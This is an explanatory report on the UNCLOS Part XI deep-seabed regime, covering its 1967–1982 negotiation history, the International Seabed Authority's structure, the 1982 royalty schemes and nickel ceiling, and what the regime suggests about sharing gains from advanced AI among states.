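# The Law of the Sea deep-seabed regime as a precedent for sharing AI gains

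## The deep-seabed treaty and the question of sharing AI gains

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is the main treaty on the use of the oceans. Part XI covers minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Its drafters declared those minerals the common heritage of mankind and created an international body in Jamaica to control their mining. They also promised poorer countries a share of the money, help in getting the technology and a part in the mining. No one had mined the deep seabed commercially then, and more than four decades later no one has, either in international waters or in any country's own waters.

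Governments and researchers now face a related problem with advanced artificial intelligence: whether, and how, to promise a share of the gains to countries that will not produce them. The seabed regime is one of the few cases in which states wrote such a promise into a treaty in advance. Its main dates are these:

- 1967: Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged the General Assembly to make the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, as Egede and Charles recount in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*.
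- 1970: On 17 December the General Assembly declared exactly that, in Resolution 2749.
- 1982: Governments concluded UNCLOS on 10 December. The United States objected to Part XI and has never joined.
- 1994: A second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, removed the compulsory transfer of technology and most of the funding duties from Part XI. UNCLOS entered into force on 16 November.
- 2025: On 24 April President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier?* (2025).
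- 2026: In January the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) let companies apply for exploration and mining rights in one step. The treaty's members ended their annual meeting in Jamaica without agreeing on mining rules, as Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reported. In November The Metals Company expected an American decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

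### Nodules and the Area

Polymetallic nodules are rocky lumps that have formed on the ocean floor over millions of years. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, which manufacturers use in batteries and electronics. The crew of the British research ship HMS *Challenger* found minerals on the deep seabed in 1873, but for most of a century nobody had a practical way to lift them. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers and mining companies began to think it feasible. The seabed also holds two other kinds of ore, polymetallic sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts. Nodules have always had priority, and UNCLOS requires regulators to write the rules for them first.

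The most important area for deep-seabed mining is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. It has the largest concentration of exploration contracts anywhere, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Metals Company's American application for a mining project there covers about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sri Lanka, up from about 25,000 in its first version, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

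UNCLOS calls the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction the Area. It makes up about 54 per cent of the world's ocean floor, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Deep-sea mining and the risks beneath the surface*. Its boundary is legal, not geological, and nodules lie on both sides of it. In November 2026, for example, the US government sold a New York company exploration leases on more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa for $6 million. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) describes the auction and the protests outside it. That seabed falls under US jurisdiction, so Part XI does not govern it and nobody owes the rest of the world a share. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is in the Area, so American permits there are a much more serious matter for the treaty's members.

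The Area includes only the seabed and what lies under it, while the water above keeps its own legal status. Part XI defines "resources" as minerals, whether solid, liquid or gas, so the duty to share does not cover fish and other living things.

### The common heritage principle in the treaty text

The wording in force is easiest to follow in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), an unofficial edition that merges the 1982 and 1994 texts. Article 136 reads in full, "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." This settles very little without the articles that follow, which contain the legal content.

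Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. Other states must not recognise such claims. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Nobody can sell the minerals while they lie on the seabed, but they can be sold once a miner has recovered them under the Authority's rules. Common heritage therefore allows private mining for profit, but it rules out the older idea that the seabed, like fish on the high seas, belongs to whoever gets there first with the right equipment.

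Article 140 requires exploration and mining to benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of where a state lies or whether it has a coast, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The Authority must provide for the "equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits" through "any appropriate mechanism", without discrimination. The article sets no percentage or formula and does not define "equitable". The drafters left those questions to rules that the Authority would make later, and it has not yet adopted a sharing mechanism.

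The legal concept of "common heritage" covers more than a share of the proceeds, which is what the term tends to mean in everyday use. Völkerrechtsblog lists six elements: a ban on appropriation, rights that belong to humankind, peaceful use, environmental protection, equitable sharing of benefits, and common management. Of these, sharing depends most on decisions nobody has made, while the ban on appropriation has bound the treaty's members since UNCLOS entered into force.

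### The Authority, its contractors and their sponsors

Every state that joins UNCLOS automatically becomes a member of the Authority, which is based in Kingston, Jamaica. The Authority now has 172 members, including the European Union. Under article 153, it organises and controls all mineral activity in the Area. Its main organs are an Assembly, a Council and a Secretariat. The treaty also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority but has never operated independently.

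The Assembly includes all members, with one vote each, and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. It elects the Council and gives final approval to the rules on sharing benefits. UNCLOS describes it as the supreme organ, but since 1994 it has had to base most of its important decisions on the Council's recommendations. If it does not accept a recommendation, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

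The Council has 36 seats, which the Assembly fills from five groups:

| Seats | Group |
|---|---|
| 4 | States with more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the metals concerned |
| 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining |
| 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals from their own territory, at least two of them developing states |
| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as landlocked, island, very populous or least developed countries |
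| 18 | States from all regions, to balance the Council geographically |

One seat in the first group is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when UNCLOS entered into force. That state was the United States, which could take the seat if it ever joined.

The voting rules let small groups block Council decisions. Most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority in the Council, and they also fail if a majority of any one chamber opposes them. Each of the three four-member groups is a chamber, so three large investors can stop a measure that the other 33 members support. The developing states elected in the last two groups form a fourth chamber. The Council needs consensus, which UNCLOS defines as the absence of any formal objection, to adopt rules on sharing benefits, regulations on exploration and mining, measures to protect developing countries from economic harm caused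 by seabed mining, and amendments to Part XI. If a member objects, the Council's president convenes a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has 14 days to look for a text that everyone can accept. If it finds none, it reports the grounds for the objection, and the proposal does not pass. Any one of the 36 members can therefore hold up the rules on sharing benefits.

To apply to the Authority, a company needs a sponsoring state, a member of UNCLOS that vouches for it and whose nationality it holds or whose nationals control it. The Council then approves a written plan of work in the form of a contract, and the company becomes a contractor. States and state-owned enterprises can also be contractors. The Authority may revise, suspend or end the contract only on grounds set out in the treaty. Miners want this security of tenure before they spend heavily on surveys and equipment.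 The sponsor must make sure that the contractor follows the rules. If damage occurs, the sponsor is liable only for its own failure to supervise, and it is not liable if it took all necessary and appropriate measures.

The sponsor can be a very small country. The Metals Company, whose head office is in Vancouver, holds exploration contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. According to The Legal 500, parts of the area it has applied for under American law overlap with those contract areas, so the company is asking the United States for the right to mine ground it already explores under the Authority. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors. None permits commercial mining, because the Authority has not approved regulations for it.

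### The AI question and the seabed comparison

The income, services and capabilities that advanced AI yields (AI gains) may go mostly to a few states and companies. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the developers of the most advanced models, chiefly the United States and China. Use of AI is also uneven. By April 2025, almost a quarter of people online in rich countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries, according to World Bank figures summarised in Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). The Bank's *World Development Report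 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit from cheap, locally adapted tools without building the largest models. If so, markets may spread much of the gains. But some proposals for benefit sharing have a second purpose, which markets would not serve. A frontier state could offer other countries part of the gains on condition that they follow common safety rules or give up risky AI development of their own. Dennis and colleagues reason that a country might do better by accepting such an offer than by entering a race it will probably lose, provided it believes the frontier state will keep its promise.

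Seabed mining is a natural place to look for experience with promises of this kind, mainly because of the timing. Gu (2026) points out in *The ISA’s approach to equitable benefit sharing* that governments negotiated UNCLOS before any of them could seriously begin to mine the deep seabed. The income they were dividing existed only in forecasts. A handful of industrial countries had the necessary companies, engineers and capital, while most of the states negotiating had none of these and knew it.

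On paper, the poorer states obtained much more than money, which Article 140 covers. Article 144 commits the Authority and its members to promote the transfer of mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing states, and to open training places for their personnel. Article 148 calls for developing states to take an effective part in the mining itself, and through the Enterprise they would also have a stake in a working mine. Dennis and colleagues similarly sort the options for sharing AI gains into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them. Part XI contains most of these promises, so a negotiator could use it to see how they fare over forty years.

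The deep-seabed regime is an imperfect precedent for sharing AI gains, for at least two reasons. First, nobody had made or owned the nodules, so calling them a common inheritance took nothing from anyone. Companies build AI systems at great expense, so a claim on the proceeds needs a different justification. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) try to provide one in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no direct hand in making it. Second, Part XI offered poorer states a way into the mining industry, whereas some AI proposals would pay them to stay out of part of the AI industry. Governments worried about dependence on foreign technology would be harder to persuade to accept that.

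Developing states had the same worry during the treaty talks of 1973 to 1982. They spoke repeatedly of their fear of what the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* calls "being left behind". They lacked the technology and finance to mine, and they wanted the rules for sharing in place before anyone else began.

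## How the negotiations of 1967 to 1980 produced the bargain

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's first ambassador to the United Nations, asked for the seabed to be put on the General Assembly's agenda. Malta had been independent only since 1964 and was one of the UN's smallest members. In an accompanying memorandum, it proposed a treaty that would bar states from appropriating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction or using it for military purposes. An international agency would control this area as trustee for all countries, and the net profits would go "primarily to promote the development of poor countries" (Galindo 2026, *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*).

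Pardo presented the plan in a speech on 1 November 1967. His legal argument was that the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf set no fixed outer limit on national claims. It gave a coastal state rights over the seabed off its shores to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to any depth where exploitation was possible, so claims could extend further out as machines improved. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese law professor, had concluded that every part of the ocean floor already belonged to some state's shelf.

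Pardo predicted a scramble for the seabed greater than the colonial one in Africa and Asia. He also warned poorer coastal states not to hope for a share of their own, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). He thought rich countries were unlikely to leave good deposits alone just because a state unable to mine them had theoretical jurisdiction over them.

Galindo finds some of these premises dubious. Lawyers could also read the 1958 text as limiting the shelf to areas near the coast, and that reading was gaining support, especially in the United States. Pardo chose the reading that made a new treaty look unavoidable. He did not invent the idea of a common heritage either. In July 1967 a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges had applied the phrase to the high seas, and Pardo quoted their resolution. Galindo attributes the speech's effect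 to its eloquence and timing.

The Assembly set up a committee of 35 states to study the question, and by 1973 the committee had 91 members. In 1969 the Assembly adopted a moratorium resolution, which was Pardo's idea. Resolution 2749 of 1970, the Declaration of Principles, adopted and expanded his proposals. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who wrote the introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), went too far in believing that the Declaration made common heritage a norm of international law.

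Governments had also agreed on the principle without agreeing on what kind of body would apply it. In 1969 the UN Secretary-General had pointed out that treating the seabed as trust property still left several arrangements open, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the "Enterprise"* (2002). An agency might mine the seabed itself, hire others to do so, issue licences or enter joint ventures. The next ten years of negotiation were largely about that choice.

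### What governments believed the seabed was worth

Pardo took his mineral figures mainly from *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*, a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining engineer. Mero had calculated how long the metals in the Pacific's nodules would last at the 1960 rate of world consumption:

| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules (billion tons) | Years of supply | Years of supply from known land reserves |
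|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 | 200,000 | 40 |

These numbers were much less certain than they looked. Pardo cited estimates of the total weight of Pacific nodules ranging from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons. The lowest estimate, for whole nodules, is about a quarter of the weight the table gives for their manganese alone, so Mero must have used a figure near the top of that range. He also compared all the metal on the Pacific floor, regardless of the cost of lifting it, with the reserves that miners had already identified on land.

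Mero's profit estimate had a similar weakness. He thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100, for a pre-tax profit of $11.50 to $71.50. But a mining operation large enough to meet all American demand for nickel would also produce three times as much manganese and twice as much cobalt as the country consumed. Pardo saw that unrestricted mining would hold metal prices down and used this as an argument for international control, but he did not adjust the profit estimate to reflect it.

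He was equally confident about the timing. He told the committee that a prototype submersible for mining nodules at depths of up to 4,000 metres was under construction and that commercial exploitation was "imminent". He expected it within ten years. The forecast was badly wrong, but few people at the time had the information to dispute it.

In June 1974, the month the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea began its first working session in Caracas, a huge ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* left Long Beach, California, for the Pacific. The CIA had built it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that its owner, the billionaire Howard Hughes, would mine the ocean floor, reportedly lifting thousands of tons of metal a week (GeoGarage, 2022). This seemed to confirm that seabed mining was near. Three months before the ship sailed, The Texas Observer (1974) had predicted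 that technology would outrun the world's laws within three to five years.

The cover story lent the forecasts support that Mero could not, because a famous businessman appeared to be staking a fortune on them. No one can say how many delegates it swayed. Even then, many people doubted that the price of manganese could justify such a ship. Newspapers exposed the story in 1975, but the optimism continued, partly because of metal prices. The San Francisco Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, calculated in 1978 that the metals in a given quantity of nodules had more than doubled in value over ten years, reaching a record in 1975. The calculation excluded the cost of raising and processing the nodules. *LOS Conference Instructions*, which American negotiators worked from, described a "rapidly developing deep seabed mining industry".

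### Licences or an international mining company

Industrial states wanted as little international administration as possible. Pardo quoted a US congressman who saw no hurry and feared that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had developed the equipment. Northcutt Ely, an American lawyer, thought the mining vessel's flag was enough to settle which country had jurisdiction, at least until competition justified a licensing system. In the summer of 1970 the United States, Britain and France put forward their own plans. The industrial states were prepared to accept an office that would license sites to companies, first come, first served, tax what they produced and pass on the money.

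Their main reason was the cost of starting. The Secretary-General's 1969 study suggested that developing seabed minerals might take about $100 million, and no company would spend that much without a secure title to its site. Industrial states also wanted cheap metals without depending on foreign suppliers. When exporters of the same metals asked for limits on production, Leigh Ratiner of the US delegation replied that consumers needed protection from artificial price increases, according to a United Nations record of the debate.

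Many developing states thought royalties alone were a poor substitute for taking part in the industry. In March 1969 Kuwait argued for a body that would organise and direct all the mining. It would usually work with companies and governments but could do part of the work itself, and it would train people from developing countries to join in. In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states submitted a working paper that was the first to use the name "the Enterprise" for an international mining company. Tanzania submitted a draft statute for a seabed authority that would mine. These proposals went well beyond Malta's 1967 memorandum, which had asked for an agency to regulate and supervise.

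Supporters of an international operator made two arguments. Under a licensing system, poor countries would receive annual payments but learn nothing about mining, whereas an international company could employ their engineers and train their managers. An international operator could also limit seabed production before it ruined the economies of countries such as Chile and Peru, which depended partly on copper.

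The plan also had obvious difficulties, most of them already identified in the Secretary-General's study. Someone would have to supply the starting capital. The machinery would involve other people's patents and trade secrets. If the company sold metal on a large scale, it would compete with the exporters it was meant to protect.

Developing states hardened their position because they were disappointed with their economic progress in the 1960s. Their economies had grown faster than those of rich countries, but their populations had grown so quickly that their income per head fell further behind (Ishimine 1978, *The Law of the Sea and Ocean Resources*). In May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Its supporters wanted full control of their own natural resources, better prices for their raw materials, access to technology and more say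 in the institutions that ran the world economy.

The seabed gave developing states a chance to apply this programme where no company or institution was yet entrenched. In *Statement made by Mr. P. B. Engo, Chairman of the First Committee* (1977), Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on the seabed, spoke of installing a new "international legal and economic order" in ocean space. Galindo counts the New International Economic Order among the ideas that expanded common heritage beyond its original meaning. In the developing states' view, an agency that only issued licences would have left the old order in place on the seabed.

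### The package deal

The seabed was only one of the subjects under negotiation. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly had decided, in Resolution 2750, to call a single conference on all the main questions of ocean law because it considered them closely related, as recorded in *First Committee, 1851st Meeting* (1971). The agenda also included fishing, pollution, scientific research and the settlement of disputes, according to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined the American role in the talks. Governments treated these subjects as a package deal, so a state could concede on one in return for something on another. No state would accept its concessions as final until it had seen the rest of the package.

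The United States cared above all about straits. Governments were moving towards a territorial sea of 12 miles, which would put any strait less than 24 miles wide entirely inside the waters of the states on its shores. Washington wanted a guaranteed right of passage, which had to cover its navy's submerged submarines and aircraft overhead. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 85109 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, sent in April 1976, shows how it pursued this right. All embassies were to deliver the same speech, but the one in Cairo was also to express the hope that Egypt would drop its opposition on straits. The embassy in Nairobi was to ask Kenya to reconsider its view that the waters of the new coastal zones should not count as high seas.

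Many coastal developing states wanted those zones more than anything else. Each state would control the fish and minerals within 200 miles of its shore, while foreign ships kept their freedom to sail through. The zones also took in major deposits of oil and gas, and offshore oil was already a working industry. American wells at sea had produced 240 million barrels in 1965. The conference was therefore assigning the seabed's proven wealth to coastal states and leaving mostly the nodules that Mero had written about as the common heritage of mankind. Landlocked countries, which could claim no zone, did worst.

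Developing states could not start a seabed mining company without the industrial states' help, while the industrial states could threaten to go ahead alone. In his 1976 speech *The Law of the Sea*, given in New York, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said his country "could gain a great deal unilaterally in the near term", though he expected that course to end in constant conflict.

Developing states were a majority of the roughly 150 countries at the conference, and only a treaty that most of those countries accepted could give a miner a title that others would respect. Several developing states also lay beside straits that the American and Soviet navies used, so agreement on passage depended partly on them. Both facts gave developing states bargaining power, but only as long as the seabed, straits and coastal zones stayed in one treaty.

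### Kissinger's offers and the parallel system

By 1976 the seabed committee was deadlocked. Under the developing states' plan, the Enterprise would mine, and the Authority would admit other operators only until the Enterprise could do without them. The industrial powers insisted on a permanent right of access for their companies on the same conditions as the Enterprise, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1977)139* (1977). Some delegations looked for alternatives. According to a United Nations record of the talks, one proposed that only states should hold contracts. Companies would work on the states' behalf and under their responsibility, with limits on the area, the time and the quantity of minerals.

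Kissinger outlined the eventual compromise in a speech on 8 April 1976. The United States would accept an Enterprise, provided that it mined under the same conditions as everyone else and that states and their companies had guaranteed access. It would also accept a rule requiring each contractor to present two mine sites to the Authority, which would choose one for the contractor and keep the other for itself or for developing countries. The contractor would not know which site it would get, so it would have good reason to offer two of equal value. The Enterprise would receive a surveyed site without paying for the survey. This became the parallel system, in which private and international mining would proceed side by side.

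Under terms Kissinger added, all miners would contribute to a fund for the international community, primarily for the poorest countries. For a fixed period, the treaty would limit seabed production to a quantity tied to the growth of the nickel market. Some of the revenue would help land-based producers adjust, and the State Department told its embassies in Lima and Santiago to draw attention to this help.

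The April package did not provide the money and machines the Enterprise needed most. Without them, a reserved site was of little use, and equal conditions would have favoured companies that already had them. Later in 1976 Kissinger offered American help in financing the Enterprise and providing it with technology. This made the compromise more attractive to developing states, which could accept private mining if the Enterprise really would be able to mine as well. Washington made the offer to secure guaranteed access and keep the talks on straits alive.

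The European Commission reported that the conference's fifth session, in the summer of 1976, made little if any progress on the seabed and spent much of its time on procedure. Over the next four years, delegates worked the parallel system into the draft treaty and argued about how much each miner would pay, who would lend the Enterprise its capital, and what would happen if nobody would sell it equipment. Their answers became the treaty's rules on revenue sharing and compulsory technology transfer, most of which had been drafted by 1980.

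## The 1982 rules for sharing mining revenue

Annex III, article 13 of UNCLOS set what each miner would pay the International Seabed Authority. No miner has paid a production charge under it. The United States objected to the terms, and in 1994 governments replaced most of them with general principles. One principle is that seabed miners should pay rates within the range that miners on land pay, according to the Authority's workshop summary *DSM* (2017). The Authority has not yet settled the new royalty, so the 1982 terms are still the only full set of mining payments that governments have adopted for the international seabed.

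In the official UN text, the article opens by listing the aims of the payments. Two of them conflict, because the Authority was to obtain "optimum revenues" but also attract investment and technology to an industry that did not yet exist. The terms also had to enable the Enterprise to mine at the same time as private companies, and they could not subsidise any contractor so heavily that it gained an artificial advantage over mines on land.

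### Fees and the choice of scheme

A company applying for a contract would pay $500,000 to cover the cost of processing its application, and the Authority would refund any amount it did not spend. Once the contract took effect, the company would owe a fixed fee of $1 million a year, whether or not it was mining. A contractor that needed ten years to explore its site and build its equipment would therefore have paid $10.5 million before it sold any metal. The Authority would waive the annual fee if its own limits on production delayed the start of mining.

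Once commercial production began, the contractor would pay either the annual fee or a production charge, whichever was larger. The production charge was a percentage of the market value of the processed metals from the site, calculated as the quantity produced multiplied by the year's average price. "Processed metals" were metals in the most basic form normally traded on international markets, so the charge was based on the value of refined nickel and copper, not of the much cheaper raw nodules.

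Within a year of starting production, each contractor had to choose between two schemes:

- **Charge only.** The contractor paid 5 per cent of the value of its metals in the first ten years of production and 12 per cent after that.
- **Mixed.** The contractor paid a smaller production charge, 2 per cent at first and 4 per cent later, plus a share of its net proceeds from mining. The share rose with the return on its investment.

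The mixed scheme's shares worked like income tax brackets, so a higher rate applied only to the part of the proceeds above each threshold:

| Part of the net proceeds from mining | Authority's share, first period | Authority's share, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a 10 per cent return | 35% | 40% |
| From 10 to 20 per cent | 42.5% | 50% |
| 20 per cent and above | 50% | 70% |

### Net proceeds, attributable share and the two periods

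A contractor's net proceeds were its revenue minus its operating costs and one year's instalment of its development costs. Operating costs included wages, transport, processing, interest and the production charge. Development costs covered ships, plant, exploration and research, and the contractor deducted what it had spent before production in ten equal annual instalments. It could not deduct income tax, so the Authority took its share from pre-tax profit.

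A nodule company would usually also transport and process the nodules, and the drafters wanted the Authority to have a claim only on the profit from mining the common heritage. They therefore divided a company's net proceeds in proportion to its development costs. If mining equipment and exploration made up 30 per cent of those costs, then 30 per cent of the net proceeds were attributed to mining. For a company producing mainly cobalt, copper and nickel, this share could not be lower than 25 per cent. A company that only mined, and sold its nodules unprocessed, had to count all its net proceeds as coming from mining.

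The rates in the table are therefore much less severe than they look. For a company at the 25 per cent minimum, the top rate of 70 per cent took only 17.5 per cent of each additional dollar of total net proceeds.

A contractor's return on investment for a year was its attributable net proceeds divided by the development costs of the mining side of its business. The first period lasted until the contractor had earned back its development costs, plus interest of 10 per cent a year on the unrecovered balance. The second period ran from the following year to the end of the contract. If paying the 4 per cent charge in the second period would have reduced a year's return to below 15 per cent, the charge dropped back to 2 per cent for that year.

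A company that sold nickel to its own subsidiary could have hidden profit by setting a low price. The Authority could therefore recalculate any such transaction at the price unrelated buyers and sellers would have agreed. It could also reject interest costs if it thought a contractor's debt was unreasonably high by normal commercial standards. The mixed scheme depended on these powers and on auditors who could use them, whereas the charge-only scheme needed little more than production figures and prices.

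### What one mine would have paid

An imaginary company has spent $1.2 billion on development, a quarter of it ($300 million) on mining. In one year early in the first period, it sells $300 million worth of metals. Its operating costs are $80 million, including the production charge, and it writes off $120 million of development costs, leaving net proceeds of $100 million.

Under the charge-only scheme, the company pays 5 per cent of $300 million, which is $15 million. Under the mixed scheme, it pays 2 per cent, or $6 million, plus a share of its attributable net proceeds, which are 25 per cent of $100 million, or $25 million. Those proceeds are a return of about 8 per cent on the $300 million, so they all fall in the lowest bracket, and the Authority takes 35 per cent, or $8.75 million. The total is $14.75 million, almost the same as under the charge-only scheme.

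In a bad year, the company owes less under the mixed scheme. Suppose it sells the same amount of metal, but its costs rise by $100 million and use up all its net proceeds. Under the charge-only scheme, it still owes $15 million despite making no profit. Under the mixed scheme, it owes only the $6 million charge, and if it made a loss, it could also deduct that loss from its proceeds in the next two years.

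By the eleventh year the rates are higher under both schemes. If the company had $1.2 billion outstanding when production began and every year resembled the ordinary year above, it would have earned that sum back with interest in the ninth year and would now be in the second period. It has also finished writing off its initial costs, which raises net proceeds to $214 million and the return to nearly 18 per cent.

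| Payment to the Authority ($ million) | Charge only | Mixed: charge | Mixed: share of proceeds | Mixed: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary early year | 15 | 6 | 8.75 | 14.75 |
| Early year with no net proceeds | 15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Year 11 | 36 | 12 | 23.75 | 35.75 |

For this mine, the schemes differ mostly in how much risk the company bears. A company that paid only the production charge would keep more of the profit in very good years and do worse in poor ones. The mixed scheme moved part of that risk to the Authority, whose income would rise and fall with the metal markets.

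Sales of $300 million are a cautious figure by the standards of the time. The United Nations' *Possible impact of the convention, with special reference to article 151* (1982), a report by the Secretary-General, assumed a mine that would process 3 million tons of nodules a year and produce 38,000 tons of nickel, 3,500 of cobalt and 30,000 of copper. At the report's prices, these metals would have sold for about $440 million. Nearly a third of that came from cobalt, at $17.50 a pound. But cobalt had sold for between $1.50 and $4.50 a pound for years before supplies from Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) were disrupted in 1978. At $4.50, the mine's sales would have been about $340 million.

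### Where the money would go

The miners' payments would go into the Authority's funds, together with members' contributions, transfers from the Enterprise, loans and gifts. Article 173 required the Authority to use these funds for its administrative expenses first. Members' contributions, set on a scale based on the one for the UN budget, would cover those expenses until the Authority had enough income of its own.

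After that, the treaty did not rank the uses of the money. The Authority "may" share what was left among states, use it to fund the Enterprise, or compensate developing countries that seabed mining had harmed, and this list was not exhaustive. The Authority could therefore spend everything that was left on the Enterprise without breaching article 173, even if governments expected yearly payments.

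The amounts would have been small at first. Four mines like the imaginary one would together have paid about $60 million in an ordinary early year. Divided equally among the roughly 150 countries at the conference, that would have been $400,000 each before administrative costs. At the year-11 rates, each country would have received a little under $1 million. The Enterprise could have used all of this money, since building one $1.2 billion mine would have taken twenty years of the early payments.

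An equal division is only an illustration, because the treaty contains no formula for dividing the money. Article 13 specified the rates miners would pay to the nearest half percentage point, but for states' shares the treaty gave only a standard of equitable sharing, in article 140, and a procedure, in article 160. Under that procedure, the Council would recommend rules and the Assembly would approve them or send them back. The 1982 text already required the Council to reach consensus on these recommendations, and the 1994 Agreement later strengthened the Council in other ways.

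The Secretary-General's 1969 study, which the International Seabed Authority reprints, identified two ways to regulate the distribution of profits, in the founding treaty or through decisions of the agency's governing body. Governments set the miners' payments in the treaty and left the states' shares to the agency. This was probably easier, because companies had to know their costs before they invested, while states could wait until there was something to divide. "Equitable" was also hard to turn into numbers. Nguyen, Nguyen and Trong point out in *Equitable benefit sharing in the exploitation of common heritage of mankind areas* (2025) that what counts as fair depends on the context.

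However, the states' shares could have been part of the package deal in 1982, when a government that disliked the formula might have accepted it in return for something else. Once the treaty was complete, the Council would have to settle the formula as a separate issue. The finance committee took up the rules only in 2018, according to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*.

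Under the 1982 rules, the Assembly would call a conference fifteen years after the first commercial production to review the whole system, including whether it had led to equitable sharing.

### The ceiling on nickel

Seabed mining could also hurt developing countries by lowering the price of the metals they exported. Kissinger had offered in 1976 to tie seabed production to growth in the nickel market, and article 151 turned that offer into a formula. Nickel was the obvious choice because it would bring in more than half the revenue of the mine described in the Secretary-General's report.

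No contractor could begin commercial production without an authorization for a stated quantity of nickel a year. The Authority would issue authorizations until they reached a ceiling, which it would calculate as follows:

1. An interim period would begin five years before the year of the first planned commercial production. It would last up to 25 years, or less if the review conference ended or a suitable commodity agreement took effect sooner.
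2. The Authority would fit a trend line to the latest 15 years of world nickel consumption.
3. Seabed miners could first supply an amount equal to five years of growth on that line, up to the year before production began.
4. After that, they could supply 60 per cent of any further growth.

Suppose that trend consumption rose from 800,000 to 930,000 tons over the five years. The ceiling would start at 130,000 tons. If consumption later reached 1,030,000 tons, the ceiling would rise by 60 per cent of the extra 100,000, to 190,000 tons. Other producers would supply the remaining 40,000 tons of that growth.

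If the trend showed growth of less than 3 per cent a year, the Authority would use 3 per cent, to protect seabed miners and consumers from a stagnant market. The ceiling still could not exceed the total growth on the actual trend line since the interim period began. Seabed mines could therefore take more than 60 per cent of the later growth in a slow market, and sometimes all of it.

The United Nations report put the ceiling at 174,900 tons if mining began in 1985, almost a quarter of world consumption in 1980. Over twenty years the ceiling would rise to 480,100 tons if consumption grew by 2 per cent a year, or to 1,154,800 tons at 5 per cent. The treaty reserved 38,000 tons for the Enterprise's initial production, the annual output of one mine in the report. No other plan of work could exceed 46,500 tons a year. The initial ceiling would have allowed four mines of the report's size, including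 the Enterprise's, and part of a fifth.

If companies applied for more than the ceiling allowed, the Authority would have to choose among them. It would favour applicants who looked most likely to perform, who would bring in revenue earlier, or who had already spent the most on exploration. Those who missed out would have priority in later rounds.

### Who gained from the ceiling

Article 150 refers to protecting developing countries, but the ceiling protected anyone who mined nickel on land. The largest beneficiaries would have included Canadian companies, which had long dominated the market and set its price. Some developing countries would have gained too. Most estimates put the cost of seabed nickel above that of nickel from the sulphide ores mined in Canada and below that of nickel from laterites, the tropical ores on which many developing countries relied. Laterite mines were therefore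 more vulnerable to seabed competition, and they were already cutting output in the recession of the early 1980s.

Cobalt exporters had much weaker protection. The treaty limited cobalt, copper and manganese only indirectly, by letting a miner produce as much of each as came with its permitted nickel. Seabed copper would have been a small addition to a very large market, but the world used far less cobalt, about 29,800 tons in 1979.

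In March 1982, shortly before the end of the conference, African producers pressed for figures. The Secretary-General's report had not estimated the harm to any country, on the grounds that governments had not agreed on the data or the methods. The United Nations' *First Committee, 55th meeting* (1982) records that Zambia's delegate, supported by Zaire, Zimbabwe, Gabon and Chile, supplied a list of assumptions for the Secretariat to use. The British delegate replied that the effects could only be estimated and that a full study would be premature. Zambia answered that it wanted only an outline of the main dangers, and the committee agreed.

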